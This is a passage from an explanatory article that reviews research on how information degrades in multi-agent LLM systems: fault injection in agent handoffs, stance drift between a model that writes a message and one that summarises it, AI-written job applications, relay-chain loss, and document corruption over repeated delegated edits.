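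A second path did little to reduce silent failures, presumably because no step compared the two copies. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs in the sequential topology and 16.6% in the flat one. Since most other failures had disappeared, just over half of those that remained in the flat topology were silent. The most harmful fault also depended on the task. In the flat topology, a change of meaning caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail, but only 3.1% of software runs. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping runs and every software run to fail, because the software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision.

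Changing the model helped much less than changing the topology. On 1,408 faulted cases common to all the set-ups, using a different model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat topology fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes fixed almost entirely different cases. A model can't use evidence it never receives, but the choice of model did matter where the evidence remained available. In the flat topology, results ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% across models.

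Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, also found no benefit from a larger model. Tool faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and gpt-oss-120B did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than gpt-oss-20B did. Neither study included the strongest commercial models, which might be better at noticing that something is missing.

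### Resending messages and checking evidence

Zhou and colleagues tried two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. Execution-side protection resends lost requests and suppresses duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires, and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent.

Of the 106 failures without protection, execution-side protection rescued 67.9% and evidence protection rescued the remaining 32.1%. Each rescued cases that the other could not. Resending messages and suppressing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. The evidence check raised success from 55.6% to 100% when content was incomplete. On the harder forum tasks, it restored success to 77.8%, the same rate as without faults. Mazumder and Lia saw a similar division with their weakest agent. Retrying raised the agent's success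 with timeouts from 3 of 10 scenarios to all 10, but the agent handled only 3 or 4 of the 10 stale-data scenarios, whatever protection they added.

If an agent updates a support ticket and the reply gets lost, resending the request may apply the update twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested 200 cases with a crash or a repeated request, and simple systems duplicated the action in 117 of them. A system with full protection, including a fixed identifier for each action so that the target could recognise a repeat, duplicated none. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target's records after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome stayed unclear in all 100 cases where the crash had followed the action. The work is a single-author preprint with constructed cases on single machines, so the proportions may not carry over to other settings. The problem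 is an old one. Saltzer and colleagues pointed out that a network cannot suppress a duplicate request created by the application, because the two requests reach the network as different messages.

Evidence protection works only if good evidence can still get through by some route. In one test, Zhou and colleagues ran each condition 18 times. When the fault corrupted only the first handoff, the two protections together rescued all 18 sequential runs. When it also corrupted the messages that delivered the newly fetched evidence, they rescued none. The flat runs still succeeded through the direct link, but all 18 failed when the fault corrupted that link too. Another copy of corrupted evidence contains the same error, and a fresh observation doesn't help if the fault alters it on the way.

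The check also depends on a list of what the message must contain. These tasks included one, but the developer of a system that writes open-ended reports would have to write it. An intact message with false content could still pass.

### What injected faults say about deployed systems

The 80.2% is the chance that a run fails once a fault has occurred. To estimate how many deployed runs fail because of faults, a developer would also need to know how often faults occur, which an experiment that injects them cannot show. Suppose, for illustration, that one handoff in a thousand goes wrong and a run has twenty handoffs. About 2% of runs would then have a fault. If faults cause 97% of the affected runs that would otherwise succeed to fail, as in the sequential topology, the system loses about 1.9% of its successful runs. With the flat topology's figures, it loses between 0.7% and 1.2%. A different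 fault rate would change these losses in proportion.

The damage per fault also depends on the mix of faults. Zhou and colleagues gave six faults equal weight in the main experiment, and five of them affected the evidence handoff, where the chain has no other source for the evidence. Jia and colleagues instead sent MetaGPT duplicated, circular and misdirected messages, and it still solved more than 93% of the tasks it could solve without faults. Its software discards repeated messages and detects loops, which is much easier than replacing missing evidence.

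To get a more realistic mix of failures, Iannillo and colleagues classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that provide tools through MCP. In the mix they drew from reported failures, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or unusable content with no error message, and 9.7% were delays or missing responses. They state that these are shares of reports, not operational failure rates, and that reports over-represent persistent, reproducible faults. Silent faults are probably under-represented, as in any count of reported issues. The figures also concern tools, and messages between agents may fail in different proportions. Developers could measure the failure rate in their own systems by logging every message as sent and as received and counting the differences.

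## When one machine writes a message and another summarises it

A message can arrive intact and still misstate what the sender meant, because models may have rewritten it at both ends. Suppose someone gives a model a few points and gets back a long, polite email. The recipient, who has forty other emails to read, asks another model for the main points. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, call this a "communication theater", in which senders inflate their ideas and recipients compress them again. They don't measure how often this happens, but expanding and summarising text with models are both routine. Writing tasks, including drafting, editing and summarising, made up more than 40% of work-related ChatGPT use in the year to June 2025, according to figures that Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) cite in *Stance Drift*.

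### Twenty words in, sixteen words out

Suppose a transport planner gives her model a twenty-word note: "Delays fell 8% on the eleven monitored routes. Winter figures provisional. Leaning towards keeping the new timetable. Reply by Thursday." The model expands it into a 200-word email that opens with a paragraph on why punctuality matters to passengers, describes the 8% as an encouraging result of the new timetable, and recommends keeping it. The email mentions the eleven routes and the provisional figures in a subordinate clause, and closes by offering a call. The recipient's model summarises the email in sixteen words: "Delays fell 8% under the new timetable. She recommends keeping it. Reply by Thursday; call offered."

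The summary keeps the 8% and the deadline. But the first model added an offer the planner never made, attributed the improvement to the timetable, and turned a leaning into a recommendation. The second model dropped both limits on the figure. A check that compares the summary with the email would find only the missing limits, because the other three changes are already in the email. The planner could find those by reading the draft, but she would have to read 200 words to check twenty.

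Her colleague would have been better off with the original points, which take about as long to read as the summary. He can't learn more about her opinion from the email than from the points, since the points were the model's only source for it.

A long version is useful when it contains something the recipient lacks. The model may have drawn on earlier emails or an attached report, or the recipient may be new to the subject and need the terms explained. Bad news may need careful wording, and some messages have to serve as a record for people reading them years later. In these cases a summary can remove what made the long version useful. A sender who isn't sure what the recipient needs can put her own points at the top and the explanation below.

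### Measuring whether a position survives

Liu and colleagues measured how often models make changes like this one, in which the planner's leaning became a recommendation. They took 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In each trial, a model received a proposition and a stance and wrote an argument of at most 100 words, under instructions not to mention the stance by name. The same model, in a separate call with no access to the first call's context, then read the argument and picked the stance it seemed to express. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of proposition and stance.

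They recorded the results in a transition matrix, a table with a row for each starting stance and a column for each recovered one. Each entry is the probability of ending at the column's stance after starting from the row's. If every stance survived, the diagonal from top left to bottom right would contain only ones, and the rest of the table only zeros. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal over all stances and propositions. Random guessing would give 0.2. For GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, the calculation is

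(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

| Starting stance | Preserved | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | Hardly any change |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 became "agree strongly", 0.076 changed sides |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.297 took a side |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 became "disagree strongly" |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.011 changed sides, 0.008 became "disagree" |

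Three kinds of change account for most of the drift in every model. In polarisation, a moderate stance becomes the extreme one on the same side. In deviation from neutrality, a neutral stance becomes an opinion. In flipping, agreement, whether moderate or extreme, becomes disagreement, or the reverse. Less often, extreme stances become moderate or opinions become neutral.

The average of 0.593 weights the five stances equally, but real senders may not hold them equally often. GPT-5.4 would preserve about 99% of opinions if every sender held a strong one, and about 14% if every sender held a moderate one. Much office email probably expresses moderate opinions.

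None of the nine models exceeded 0.7. The last column of the table below treats "agree" and "agree strongly" as the same answer, and likewise the two forms of disagreement, so it also includes the messages that changed only in strength.

| Model | Preservation rate | Polarisation | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality | Side preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.95 |
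| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.89 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0.83 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.68 |

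GPT-5.4 does well by this looser standard, and most of its errors are about how strongly the sender feels. The three weakest models get even the sender's side wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the drift. They gave GPT-4o-mini worked examples, shuffled the order of the answers, had it choose a stance in words before choosing a letter, and asked it to check its own output. None of these changed the rate by more than 0.02. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose to 0.637 when they asked both calls to review their output as an impartial third party would. It reached 0.775, the best result in the study, when they also set the model to reason at medium effort.

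Nearly all of this gain came from the moderate stances. The score for "agree" rose from 0.147 to 0.722 and for "disagree" from 0.136 to 0.666, while "neutral" fell from 0.703 to 0.607. When only the side of the stance is scored, and not its strength, the best configuration gets 0.913, slightly below the 0.923 that GPT-5.4 got without help. Extra reasoning therefore made the model much better at conveying how firmly a sender holds a view, but not which view the sender holds.

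### Telling "agree" from "agree strongly"

All nine models polarised more than they moderated, and for GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.328 and 0.002. This imbalance suggests that the measured drift doesn't come mainly from the scale. The scale's labels are vague, and people might confuse them as often as models do, but a model that merely found the two strengths hard to tell apart should err in both directions about equally.

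Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4 with people on a small scale. Nine annotators each read 100 of its arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", twenty for each starting stance, and chose a label for each argument without help from AI. Using the majority label as the reference, the researchers attributed any difference between it and the starting stance to the writing, and any difference between it and GPT-5.4's usual reading to the extraction.

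The majority of people gave the intended label to all twenty arguments written to "disagree" and to nineteen of the twenty written to "disagree strongly". So the arguments on this side of the scale did differ in strength, and people could see the difference. GPT-5.4 labelled all twenty "disagree" arguments as "disagree strongly".

The arguments meant to "agree" went wrong when they were written, and the majority read every one as disagreement. One that was supposed to support abandoning AI begins "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." A recipient who read the whole text would also have been misled, and checking the summary against the text would not have caught the reversal. Of the twenty neutral arguments, the majority saw an opinion in five, and GPT-5.4's reading differed from the majority's in thirteen.

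Individual annotators matched the majority label 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4. The objection is partly right, since about a quarter of human labels differed from the majority. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. The annotators also had the advantage of seeing all 100 arguments, so they could compare mild ones with strong ones, while the model saw one argument at a time. The proposition is also unusual, because every argument written to "agree" with it changed sides, whereas only 7.6% of GPT-5.4's "agree" messages did so across all 112 propositions. The comparison shows that people can read strength more accurately than GPT-5.4 did on one topic, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in general.

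The study's instructions also limit its findings, because they did not allow the writing model to name its stance. The summarising model had to infer it from the tone and the reasons. An email can contain the words "I'm leaning towards keeping it, but not strongly", which give the summarising model something to copy. None of the study's remedies allowed this, so it is not known whether it would help. The study also covers only two steps, with the same model at both ends, and leaves longer chains to future work.

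### Summaries in everyday use

Email tools save time. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms, in which workers with access to a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. It also cites a Microsoft report in which 64% of surveyed users of its Copilot assistant said they spent less time processing email. Neither figure measures whether the recipients came away with the right facts, and a worker can save time with a summary but miss a condition that it left out.

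The closest evidence on accuracy concerns news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested three web browsers' summaries of news articles. Most summaries were mostly accurate, but only 42.1% of Comet's, 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's were fully accurate. Email summaries could be more or less accurate than these. Many emails are shorter than a news article, which leaves less to get wrong. But journalists usually put the main point first, while an email may have its one important condition in the last line. An email may also rely on things only the two correspondents know.

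A summary can also get every fact right and still leave a wrong impression. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) followed an older woman who shared daily summaries of her activities, which a model wrote from sensor data, with a family member who lived elsewhere. At the first check-in, she complained that the summaries were inaccurate. When she and the researchers went through several days together, they found few errors, but the phrasing bothered her because it made it sound as if she "did nothing" all day. The researchers had been approving the summaries before delivery, but someone checking only the facts would have no reason to stop such a text. The system let her remove sentences before her relative saw them, and she removed ten over three months. But the sender of an email usually doesn't see the summary that the recipient's software makes of it.

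### Letting the recipient ask

Rafi and colleagues propose skipping the long email. In their design, LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), an interview agent asks the sender what she wants to convey and follows up on anything unclear. An extraction agent turns the transcript into a structured record, which the sender can correct. Recipients then put questions to a query agent, which is supposed to answer only from that record. In the bus example, the colleague could ask which routes the 8% covers, and the agent would find the eleven routes in the record.

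As in the lookup task, the recipient asks first, and here the sender does not have to be present. But the query agent can answer only from what the interview captured, and it has to report when the record contains no answer.

Rafi and colleagues built a version for academic papers, with Anthropic's Claude in all three roles, and tested it on five published papers while experts played the authors. Human graders rated the record of abstracts and main contributions 85–90% accurate, but the record of methods and statistics only 60–70%. A result such as "94.3% accuracy" could be recorded as "high accuracy was achieved". When the researchers ran the extraction agent ten times on one transcript, at different randomness settings, one limitation the author mentioned appeared in seven of the ten records.

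They also put fifty questions to the query agent. It answered 82% of the answerable ones accurately. When the record contained no answer, it invented a plausible one 31% of the time, and it rarely expressed any uncertainty. The test is very small, and if its three types of question were equally common, the 31% represents about five invented answers. Still, an invented answer does more harm here than in an ordinary chatbot, because the recipient takes it for the sender's own position and has no email to compare it with. Rafi and colleagues suggest remedies including links from each entry in the record to the sender's actual words, which would let a recipient check an answer in seconds.

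### What effort tells a reader

The recipient of a handwritten letter or a carefully composed email learns that the sender took the trouble to write it, which even a perfect record of the content would omit. Economists call this kind of effort a costly signal, after a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973. A signal is informative if sending it is easy enough to be worthwhile for those who have the quality in question and too hard for those who lack it.

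Suppose a proposal tailored to a job improves a freelancer's chance of being hired by an amount worth $10 to her. A programmer who knows the field can write one in a few minutes, at a cost of $4 in time. Someone who barely understands the job would need an hour, worth $15. Only the programmer writes a proposal, so the employer can tell them apart even if the proposal contains no proof of skill. If a language model cuts the cost to ten cents for both, both send a tailored proposal, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

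Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored more than 1.6 million of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the job. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

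Before ChatGPT appeared, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as a bid about $26 lower, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. In jobs posted after March 2024, it was worth only about $15. Scores had also become more spread out by then, so the value of a single point fell proportionally more, from about $9 to about $3. In the earlier period, employers were willing to pay more for applicants who showed signs of having engaged with the job, while general polish made no detectable difference. Workers who spent more time on an application also tended to score higher and were more likely to complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, however, those that took longer tended to score lower.

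Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These results come from a model, and nobody has observed a shift of that size. The simulation also removes the signals completely, whereas in the real data they had lost only part of their value.

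Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over eight months in 2023, before and after it gave some of its paying members an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers could not see who used the tool. The link between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant weakened by 51.8%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so applicants who wrote their own letters lost part of their advantage, though some of them may have used ChatGPT. Employers relied more on reputation scores, whose link with being contacted strengthened by 22%. This favours established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to prove themselves.

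Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring, in wages or in the share of jobs completed. This is compatible with the simulation, because the same number of jobs can go to different people, and total hiring fell by only 1.5% even in the simulation.

Editing a machine-written letter still seemed to help applicants, though they submitted most of these letters with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two thirds of the average offer rate for such letters. Editing may not have caused the whole difference, because workers may take more care over jobs that suit them anyway.

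### Sincerity and commitment

In a letter of thanks or condolence, the effort may matter more than what the letter says. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida showed 1,100 people emails from managers and highlighted the parts that AI had written or edited. According to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, light editing barely harmed the manager's reputation, but participants saw managers who had AI do most of the writing as uncaring and less competent. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reports that 83% of participants considered the manager sincere when AI assistance was low, but only 40% to 52% did when it was high. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%.

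PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* reports that participants criticised the senders of heavily assisted messages but did not consider the messages less effective. They also judged their own use of AI more leniently than a manager's. Cardon thinks this is because people assume they check their own drafts carefully, but suspect that a manager didn't take the time.

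Carrier Management's conclusion that employees can often detect AI-generated text doesn't follow from the study, because the researchers marked the text for the participants. Cardon notes that people in earlier research struggled to tell the difference. In another experiment, Cardon and Coman had ChatGPT and a Google tool write a correction, a congratulation and an apology. Professionals who did not know the source rated all of the messages positively, according to the University of Florida's *Should you use AI to write work emails*. Those who knew found every ChatGPT message, and one of Google's, less sincere and caring. The wording was the same, so those who knew the source were reacting to what they believed about the effort behind it.

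A manager who conceals the use of AI may therefore escape the penalty for a while. But once recipients assume that any polished email might be machine-written, they also discount those a person wrote, as the employers on Freelancer.com apparently did. A recipient who reads only a summary can't judge the effort anyway, because the sixteen words about the timetable would look the same whether the planner had spent an hour on her email or ten seconds.

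Commitment works differently from sincerity. A signed standard contract binds the signer even if a lawyer wrote every word years earlier, because the signer agreed to the terms and can be held to them. A machine-written promise can be just as good if the sender has read it and intends to keep it. The risk is a promise the sender doesn't know about, like the planner's offer of a call. Her colleague has good reason to take the offer seriously, and she may be surprised when he accepts it.

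### When the reader is a model too

People penalise senders for using AI, but models that read email may reward it. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a game called HR Simulator, in which players write emails as a human resources officer. In one of its five scenarios, they have to refuse a new employee a private office without spoiling his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o plays the recipients and judges whether each email achieved its goal.

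People passed 23.5% of the time. The best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48% and 54% of the time, and weaker models did about as well as people. The most successful emails were often human drafts that a model had rewritten. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed about 40% of the time with their own emails and nearly 100% when they rewrote human ones. This may be because people have a better idea of what to tell the employee and the models word it more politely.

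These results reflect only GPT-4o's preferences, since no human recipients took part in the judging. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the advantage of combined writing may be smaller with other judges. They attribute the advantage to tact, meaning that an email makes its point without saying too much. GPT-4o preferred a moderate amount of tact. In the private-office scenario, human emails scored too low on tact and those by Claude and Gemini too high. Rewriting a human draft brought the models closer to the preferred range, although the paper's figures show that both remained slightly above it.

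An email's success therefore depends on which model reads it. Smaller judges preferred emails that reminded the new employee of his higher salary, while larger ones preferred emails that didn't. The researchers considered the reminder tactless. More capable judges agreed with each other more often, but even the best reached an agreement score of only about 0.5 on a scale similar to kappa.

Rewriting also made the emails more alike. Human emails varied widely in warmth and formality, and the models made them all warmer and more formal. Some of the curt ones came from players who were annoyed after failing repeatedly, and the rewriting removed their annoyance. This softening of strong feelings is the opposite of what happened in the stance study, where models made mild opinions stronger, but both changes mislead the recipient about how much the sender cares. Nguyen and colleagues give the example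 of a customer whose complaint gets through a company's bureaucracy only if it is very strongly worded. When they asked a Qwen model to make emails blunt and informal, it failed until they showed it examples that people had written.

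## What survives a long chain of relays and edits

The planner's email went through two models. In a larger system, a finding may go through ten or twenty. A series of model calls is a relay chain if each call sees only the text that the previous call produced. If the third agent in a chain leaves out that the winter figures are provisional, no later agent can put this back, because none of them has the operator's records.

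### The telephone game as an experiment

Psychologists have studied chains of this kind in people since Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932. In a transmission-chain experiment, one person reads a text and retells it, the next person gets only the retelling, and so on. The experimenter then compares the versions to see what changed and in which direction.

After a first study with a language model by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield in 2023, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps from 20 texts that people had written. Each model had to rephrase the text it received, continue it, or take inspiration from it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, which are values that texts move towards wherever they start. To find them, they fitted a straight line:

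final value = I + s × initial value

A flatter line means a stronger attractor, and if the slope s is 0, every chain ends at I whatever the starting text. Suppose that for length, I is 300 characters and s is 0.5. A text of 1,000 characters then ends at 800 and one of 200 ends at 400, while one of 600 stays at 600, which is the attractor. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than restrictive ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. Texts at later steps often differed significantly from those after the first step, so a single rewrite is a poor predictor of how a long chain ends.

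In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts survive repeated translation. They had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, and a model judge checked each statement in the result against the original. Accuracy fell little in chains through French but a lot in chains through Thai. One Thai chain began with a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips, the text described a fine for a bus. After a hundred, it described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. When the researchers mixed two models and sent the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round, the original supported only about 5% of the statements after ten rounds.

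This score counts the incorrect statements in a text. A relayed message that left out nearly everything could still get a perfect score, so measuring omissions requires a list of what the original contained.

### One news story, relayed a hundred times

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city that will spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries, and listed 26 pieces of information in it. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then relayed the story through 100 steps, each a new call with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers repeated the chain 100 times.

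On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces were left at the end, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the count settled at around nine. What survived depended strongly on the kind of information:

| Kind of information | Share left after 100 steps | Steps until half was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the city | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organisation, money, quantities | About half or more | More than 100 |
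| People's names, dates, vote count | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotes, durations, claims, hedges | Less than 25% | 1 to 3 |

A hedge is wording that limits how firmly a text asserts something, such as "likely to increase". Half the hedges and half the claims disappeared in the first step. For most real systems, that early loss matters more than what happens at step 100. A team of four agents has only a few handoffs, but these figures suggest that even a single handoff could drop the word "provisional".

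Tentative claims can end up as plain assertions, as Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest, but the marked claims disappeared as fast as the hedges did. A councillor's doubt about the budget may therefore have been dropped more often than it was turned into a certainty. The figures for hedges also rest on two phrases in a single story, however many times the researchers ran the chain.

The categories they counted did not include attributions, meaning statements of who claimed or did what. The clearest evidence on attributions comes from a later test with readers, in which only 1% of those who read a relayed version could name the councillor who had voted against the project.

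At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to present the text to a human reader, which changed the count by about 0.1. The model could not see the original story, so it could have added detail only by guessing. The relayed texts stayed on topic, with a similarity to the original of about 0.78, where 1 would mean identical. A handoff check that tests only whether two texts are on the same topic would therefore miss most of the loss.

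### How much of the loss the prompt asked for

At each of the hundred relays, the researchers told the agent to "share the important parts" with the next one, so they were asking for some loss. An editor with the same instruction might also cut the number of residents who were undecided. The experiment shows what Gemini 3.0 Flash treats as unimportant, but it can't separate the effect of this instruction from the effect of relaying itself, because it used one prompt and one model throughout.

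The earlier studies suggest that the instruction strongly affects how much of a text survives. Mohamed and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B three translation prompts, and the strictest, which prohibited adding, omitting or changing any detail, kept the text closest to the original. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a temperature of 1. A strict prompt and a low temperature would probably have saved some of their 26 elements, though how many isn't clear from tests of a small model translating through French.

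A summary has to leave something out, so a developer cannot prohibit all omissions. It would make more sense to name the kinds of information that must stay, such as the limits on a figure and who supplied it.

### Certainty, arguments and emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara used the same relay prompt on ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, which ranged in certainty from "remains speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

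By the end of the chain, cautious texts had become firmer and overconfident ones milder. This differs from the two-step stance experiment, in which mild opinions came out stronger, but the models there had to argue for a view instead of passing on a text. The convergence is a problem for a receiver even where the new tone is more reasonable than the old one. A speculative finding and an established one now sound nearly the same, so the receiver can no longer judge the strength of the evidence from the tone.

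Balanced texts also lost much of their content. A text on data privacy presented three perspectives and stated that each involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, the texts retained a recognisable version of only 0.91 of the three perspectives on average, and 59% still mentioned a trade-off. Many of the final versions no longer reported what different people think and instead offered a framework for understanding the issue, often with numbered points.

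The researchers tested which arguments survive when several compete for space, using texts about apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and about a controversial speaker at a university. Each text had one strong and one weak argument on each side, where strength means how persuasive people tend to find the argument. The researchers counted how many of eight key phrases remained from each argument. Strong arguments kept 25% of their key phrases and weak ones kept 14%, while arguments for and against survived about equally well.

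When an argument was relayed on its own, its strength made little difference to how much of it survived. The weak environmental argument for apartments kept 34% of its phrases on its own but 14% when relayed alongside other arguments. Across all eight arguments, competition reduced the share of phrases kept by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, but with so few arguments this difference wasn't statistically significant. Counting phrases also treats a faithful paraphrase as a loss. Even so, an agent that asks for "the main considerations" at the end of a chain may get a list without the less obvious ones, which can be just as valid.

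Emotion faded unevenly. In posts announcing a new job, the most excited version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of intensity. The second most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below a version that had been only mildly emotional. In a second set of posts, a model judge identified the main emotion after 100 steps. It recognised anxiety in 96% of the anxious posts and anger in 94% of the angry ones, but disgust in only 4% of the disgusted ones. It labelled most of the rest as hope. The judge had to choose from five emotions with no neutral option, so some of the posts it labelled as hope may have had no clear emotion.

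The largest change came when the model rewrote the final text for a human reader. This reduced recognisable anxiety from 96% to 27% and anger from 94% to 59%, mostly by turning them into hope. An agent that reports to a person may therefore leave out a worry that every earlier agent had passed on. The same softening took the annoyance out of the players' emails in HR Simulator.

### What readers got from the relayed texts

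For each type of text, about 200 people read either an original or a version that had been through the chain and the final rewriting. Readers of the original news story averaged 81% on four factual questions, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Among readers of the relayed version, 78% knew the amount of the investment and 88% knew the level of public support, but only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create and 1% knew who had opposed it. The relayed story seems to have lost the answers to the last two questions, so poor memory probably doesn't explain the low scores on them.

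These readers rated the information as less sufficient. Those who read the relayed privacy text felt that they understood the issue less well, and those who read the relayed text about the campus speaker rated it less fair to both sides, at 4.46 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.46.

By contrast, readers found the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more credible than the originals. The cautious text's score rose from 3.78 to 4.42, and the assertive text's from 3.42 to 4.31. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relaying makes text seem more authoritative while removing substance. But they found the gain in credibility and the loss of facts in different texts, so they have not shown that readers trust a text more after it has lost its facts. They also wrote the sweetener texts to sound unusually timid or unusually sure, so readers may have had good reason to prefer a version in between.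 The experiment doesn't show whether relaying would make an ordinary paragraph, written with suitable confidence, more credible.

### Edits that ought to cancel out

Many handoffs should leave nothing out. An agent that sorts a ledger or converts its currency, for example, is supposed to return every entry. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested such work in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields from accounting to music notation.

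The method uses edits that can be undone, so nobody has to write a correct answer for every task. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, a model with no memory of the first session merges the files back into one ledger, ordered by date. If both edits are perfect, the result is equivalent to the original. Ten such round trips make 20 sessions, each starting from the documents the previous one produced. The edited documents were real and a few thousand tokens long, and each session also included related files that the task didn't require.

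A separate program for each field compared the results with the original. For recipes, the program extracted the ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg did not change the score, but changing it to 800 g lowered the score. General measures of similarity were poor substitutes for these programs. Even GPT 5.4 as a judge agreed with them only moderately, and less when the two documents were similar in length.

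After 20 sessions, the best three of 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was half. A model could score perfectly by returning every document unchanged, but in a check of more than 12,000 edits, the models had attempted at least part of the task in 94% of them. In about one edit in six, they had attempted only part. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the true losses may be somewhat larger.

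Laban and colleagues divided the lost score into deletion, which is the share of items that are missing, and corruption, which is the rest. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 70%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for 20. Deletion caused 70% or more of the loss for weak models such as GPT 4o, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models, so most of the Claude models' errors were in items that were still there. The method compares numbers of items, so dropping one ingredient and inventing another counts as corruption. A person might notice that a ledger has become shorter, but finding an altered amount requires comparing the entries, so the better models' errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

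Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98% after 20 sessions, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues connect this with training, since a program can check whether code works and reward the model for it. Agents that handle code reliably may therefore be less reliable with documents such as meeting notes.

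Four GPT models all did worse when given tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their scores fell by about 6 points on average, though GPT 5.4's fell by only 3. The models had to process two to five times as much input with the tools. A search-and-replace command can save an agent from writing out the whole document again, but the models usually wrote out files themselves when they could have changed them with code. GPT 5.4 used code most, in 45% of cases. The set-up was basic, and the tasks excluded those that a short program could solve, so a well-designed editing agent might still do better.

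The figures also describe models from early 2026 or earlier. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7% after 20 sessions, and GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Newer models will probably lose less than 25%.

### Why the loss slows down

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip. If every round trip preserved the same share of what was left, ten of them would leave

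0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.722

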